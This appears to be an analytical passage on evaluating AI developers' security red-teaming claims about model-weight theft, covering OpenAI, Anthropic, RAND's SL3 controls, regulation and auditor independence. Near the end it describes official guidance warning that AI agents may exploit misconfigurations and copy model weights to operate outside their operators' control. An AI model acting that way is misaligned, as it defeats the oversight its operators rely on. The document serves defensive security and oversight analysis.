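AI companies use the term "red teaming" for two different activities, so a reader should first check what the testers attacked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one provider 10 percent on a criterion for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. The provider had described a red-teaming network whose experts offer "early insights into emerging critical capabilities." Such experts study what a model can do, and their work provides no evidence about whether someone could steal it.

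OpenAI has described simulated attacks by the security firm SpecterOps on its corporate, cloud and production systems. SpecterOps (2026) lists OpenAI among the organizations whose red teams and defenders it has worked with. The firm emphasizes what attackers can reach after they get in. The routes it describes from its work in general include a developer's account with permissions that expose a build system's secrets, and a help-desk role that can grant access to a company's sign-on system. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that its tests at OpenAI went beyond entry.

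In its May 2025 report on the ASL-3 protections, Anthropic said it had used red-team exercises to find oversights in its controls. It also said it regularly engages "world-class penetration testers and security red teamers" to look for weaknesses that could expose its weights.

The table applies the seven questions to these statements, with the older Microsoft case for comparison.

| Question | OpenAI and SpecterOps | Anthropic, May 2025 | Microsoft's red team, 2023 or earlier |
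|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Not stated | Not stated | A valid account |
| Testers' skill and time | A specialist firm; time not stated | "World-class" testers; time not stated | The company's own red team; time not stated |
| Controls reached | Corporate, cloud and production systems tested; controls not stated | Infrastructure and product tested; controls not stated | Not stated |
| Leg-ups | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
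| Whether weights or a stand-in left | Not stated | Not stated | Yes, a real model file |
| Time to detection | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Changes since | New limits on outgoing connections after the July 2026 incident | New computing sites, some with less mature security | Not stated |

A "not stated" is not evidence of a bad result, since either developer may have a detailed report that it has not published, perhaps for good reasons. The statements show that both companies pay skilled people to attack their systems, but not that a tester tried to take weights and failed.

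The last row also limits what earlier tests can show about OpenAI today. SpecterOps wrote in April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has since changed its rules for outgoing connections, so results from before the incident apply to an earlier version of its system.

SpecterOps also has more than one tie to OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI chose it for the first group in a program that gives verified defenders access to advanced AI models for cybersecurity. SpecterOps says this access helps it improve BloodHound, its software for mapping attack routes. The same group includes Nvidia, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, so membership is weak evidence of favoritism. Still, a firm that tests a company and benefits from its programs has some reason to avoid embarrassing it in public. General praise from such a firm is therefore less persuasive than specific results that others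 can check.

Anthropic's May 2025 report contains other details that a reader might mistake for test results. The company had added more than 100 new security controls, 5.2 percent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles, and it held certifications such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. These describe the effort put into the defenses, so a developer could have all of them and still have an unnoticed route to its weights.

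The report mentions one kind of outcome, which is that outside audits of the initial design produced "important suggestions" for improving the controls. This is mildly encouraging because the auditors found things to criticize. But Anthropic didn't describe the suggestions, and an audit of a design can't show whether the finished controls work.

An April 2026 update to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. The policy also includes rules on how to select reviewers and what access they get. A reviewer with access to the full record of an exercise could put the seven questions to the company and publish the answers without the sensitive details. A reviewer who saw only a summary would add much less, because they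 would know little more than the public.

### RAND's control set for SL3

A developer may also say that it meets a recognized level of security. RAND's 2024 report made broad recommendations for its third level, and RAND published a more detailed version on August 25, 2026. *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposes 262 controls to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. RAND adapted the controls from NIST's catalog of security controls, which includes dual authorization and separation of duties. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible.

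Outsiders can check a company against the list of 262 controls, but a company that completes the list could still fail an exercise. If each control independently has a 99 percent chance of working as intended, the chance that all 262 work is 0.99^262, or about 7 percent, and on average two or three will be faulty. One faulty control need not expose the weights, because others may cover the same route. An exercise can show whether the faults together let a thief through.

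The list of attack vectors could make exercises easier to compare. A developer could report which of the 31 vectors its testers tried and which worked. If the testers tried six, readers would know that the exercise covered about a fifth of the list, though the vectors are not equally likely or dangerous.

RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them gradually within six to 12 months. This range is a judgment about feasibility, not a measurement of how long companies have taken. A developer that started from nothing on the day of publication would finish between late February and late August 2027. One that already had many of the controls could finish earlier, but a claim to have the full set in 2026 should lead readers to ask how much was in place before publication. An exercise during the rollout would test a mixture of old and new defenses, so the developer should record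 which controls were working at the time.

A developer does not meet the testing part of RAND's 2024 description of SL3 if its outside team attacks without an employee's credentials. Developers do not need to have all 262 controls in place before testing, because that year RAND listed outside red-team exercises and insider threat programs among the steps that organizations could take right away. It also advised them to reduce the number of people authorized to access weights.

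Because Anthropic's ASL-3 protections exclude "sophisticated" insiders, a company that meets ASL-3 has not shown that it meets RAND's SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds another "level 3" that should be kept separate. It sets out a parallel scale, ISL1 to ISL5, for protecting the ideas and methods behind AI models. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, insider-risk controls and network segmentation, among other measures. Some of these would also protect weights, but the two assets need different tests. If an egress limit stops testers from taking out a large stand-in file, that does not show whether they could steal a method that a thief can memorize.

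### Laws, official guidance and outside checks

Claims of legal compliance need the same care. A developer might cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or state measures such as California's SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315. Before treating such a claim as evidence about weight theft, a reader should check what the text requires on insiders, weights and testing. A company can meet a duty to describe its security without testing anything, and it can meet a duty to test its security with an outside attack that never gets past the first firewall. A rule requires an assumed-breach exercise only if it specifies that the tester starts with access to the company's systems.

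A rule that mentions "insider threats" might be about background checks, monitoring, or AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. A developer could comply with any such rule without ever running an exercise in which a tester starts with a researcher's account.

The European rules for financial firms require test reports that answer several of the seven questions. Unless another law required similar reports from an AI developer, it would produce them only by choice.

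On October 16, 2026, the U.S. agencies NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA issued voluntary guidance with ten practices for organizations that train or evaluate AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. The agencies advise organizations to design controls that assume agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. They single out copying model weights as one way an agent could keep operating outside its operator's control, and they recommend drills and independent outside auditors.

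The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's controls. An agent told to try to steal stand-in weights is following instructions, so even a successful theft in an exercise would not count. A developer could then truthfully report no control incidents in a year when an agent took the stand-in file every time it tried. Because this could mislead readers, they need the number of incidents and the results of exercises separately.

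Outside auditors can help only if they know what to check and are free to report it. Gekker and colleagues write that organizations and regulators still lack practical ways to verify whether a company meets AI security standards, even though the number of standards keeps growing. The experts they consulted ranked assessment and auditing protocols seventh in importance among ways to improve AI security, and specifications for top-tier red teaming second in cost-effectiveness.

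Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red teaming and audits to AI developers and governments, and two of them co-founded it. Irregular would probably gain business if developers followed the advice. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for signs of bias. The argument also doesn't depend on the authors' standing, because anyone can compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's published statements with the seven questions and see how little an outsider can verify.

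Gekker and colleagues recommend keeping auditors independent by separating audits from advice, rotating assessors and letting governments make spot checks. The same safeguards would also suit exercises, because a firm has a reason to report favorably if it helped design the developer's enclave or hopes for next year's contract. New assessors also bring different methods, which brings their attempts closer to the independent ones that the 53 percent limit assumes.

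Gekker and colleagues also call for research on whether the assessments work. Researchers could check whether different assessors reach the same verdict about the same company, and whether companies that do well have fewer security incidents. For weight theft, agreement between assessors would be easier to study. Two teams could attack the same enclave from the same starting position without sharing their findings. If one took the stand-in weights and the other reported that every control held, readers would have good reason to doubt any single team's report that found no failures. It would be much harder to establish whether companies that do well have fewer weight thefts, because known thefts of frontier weights are rare and a company may not notice one.
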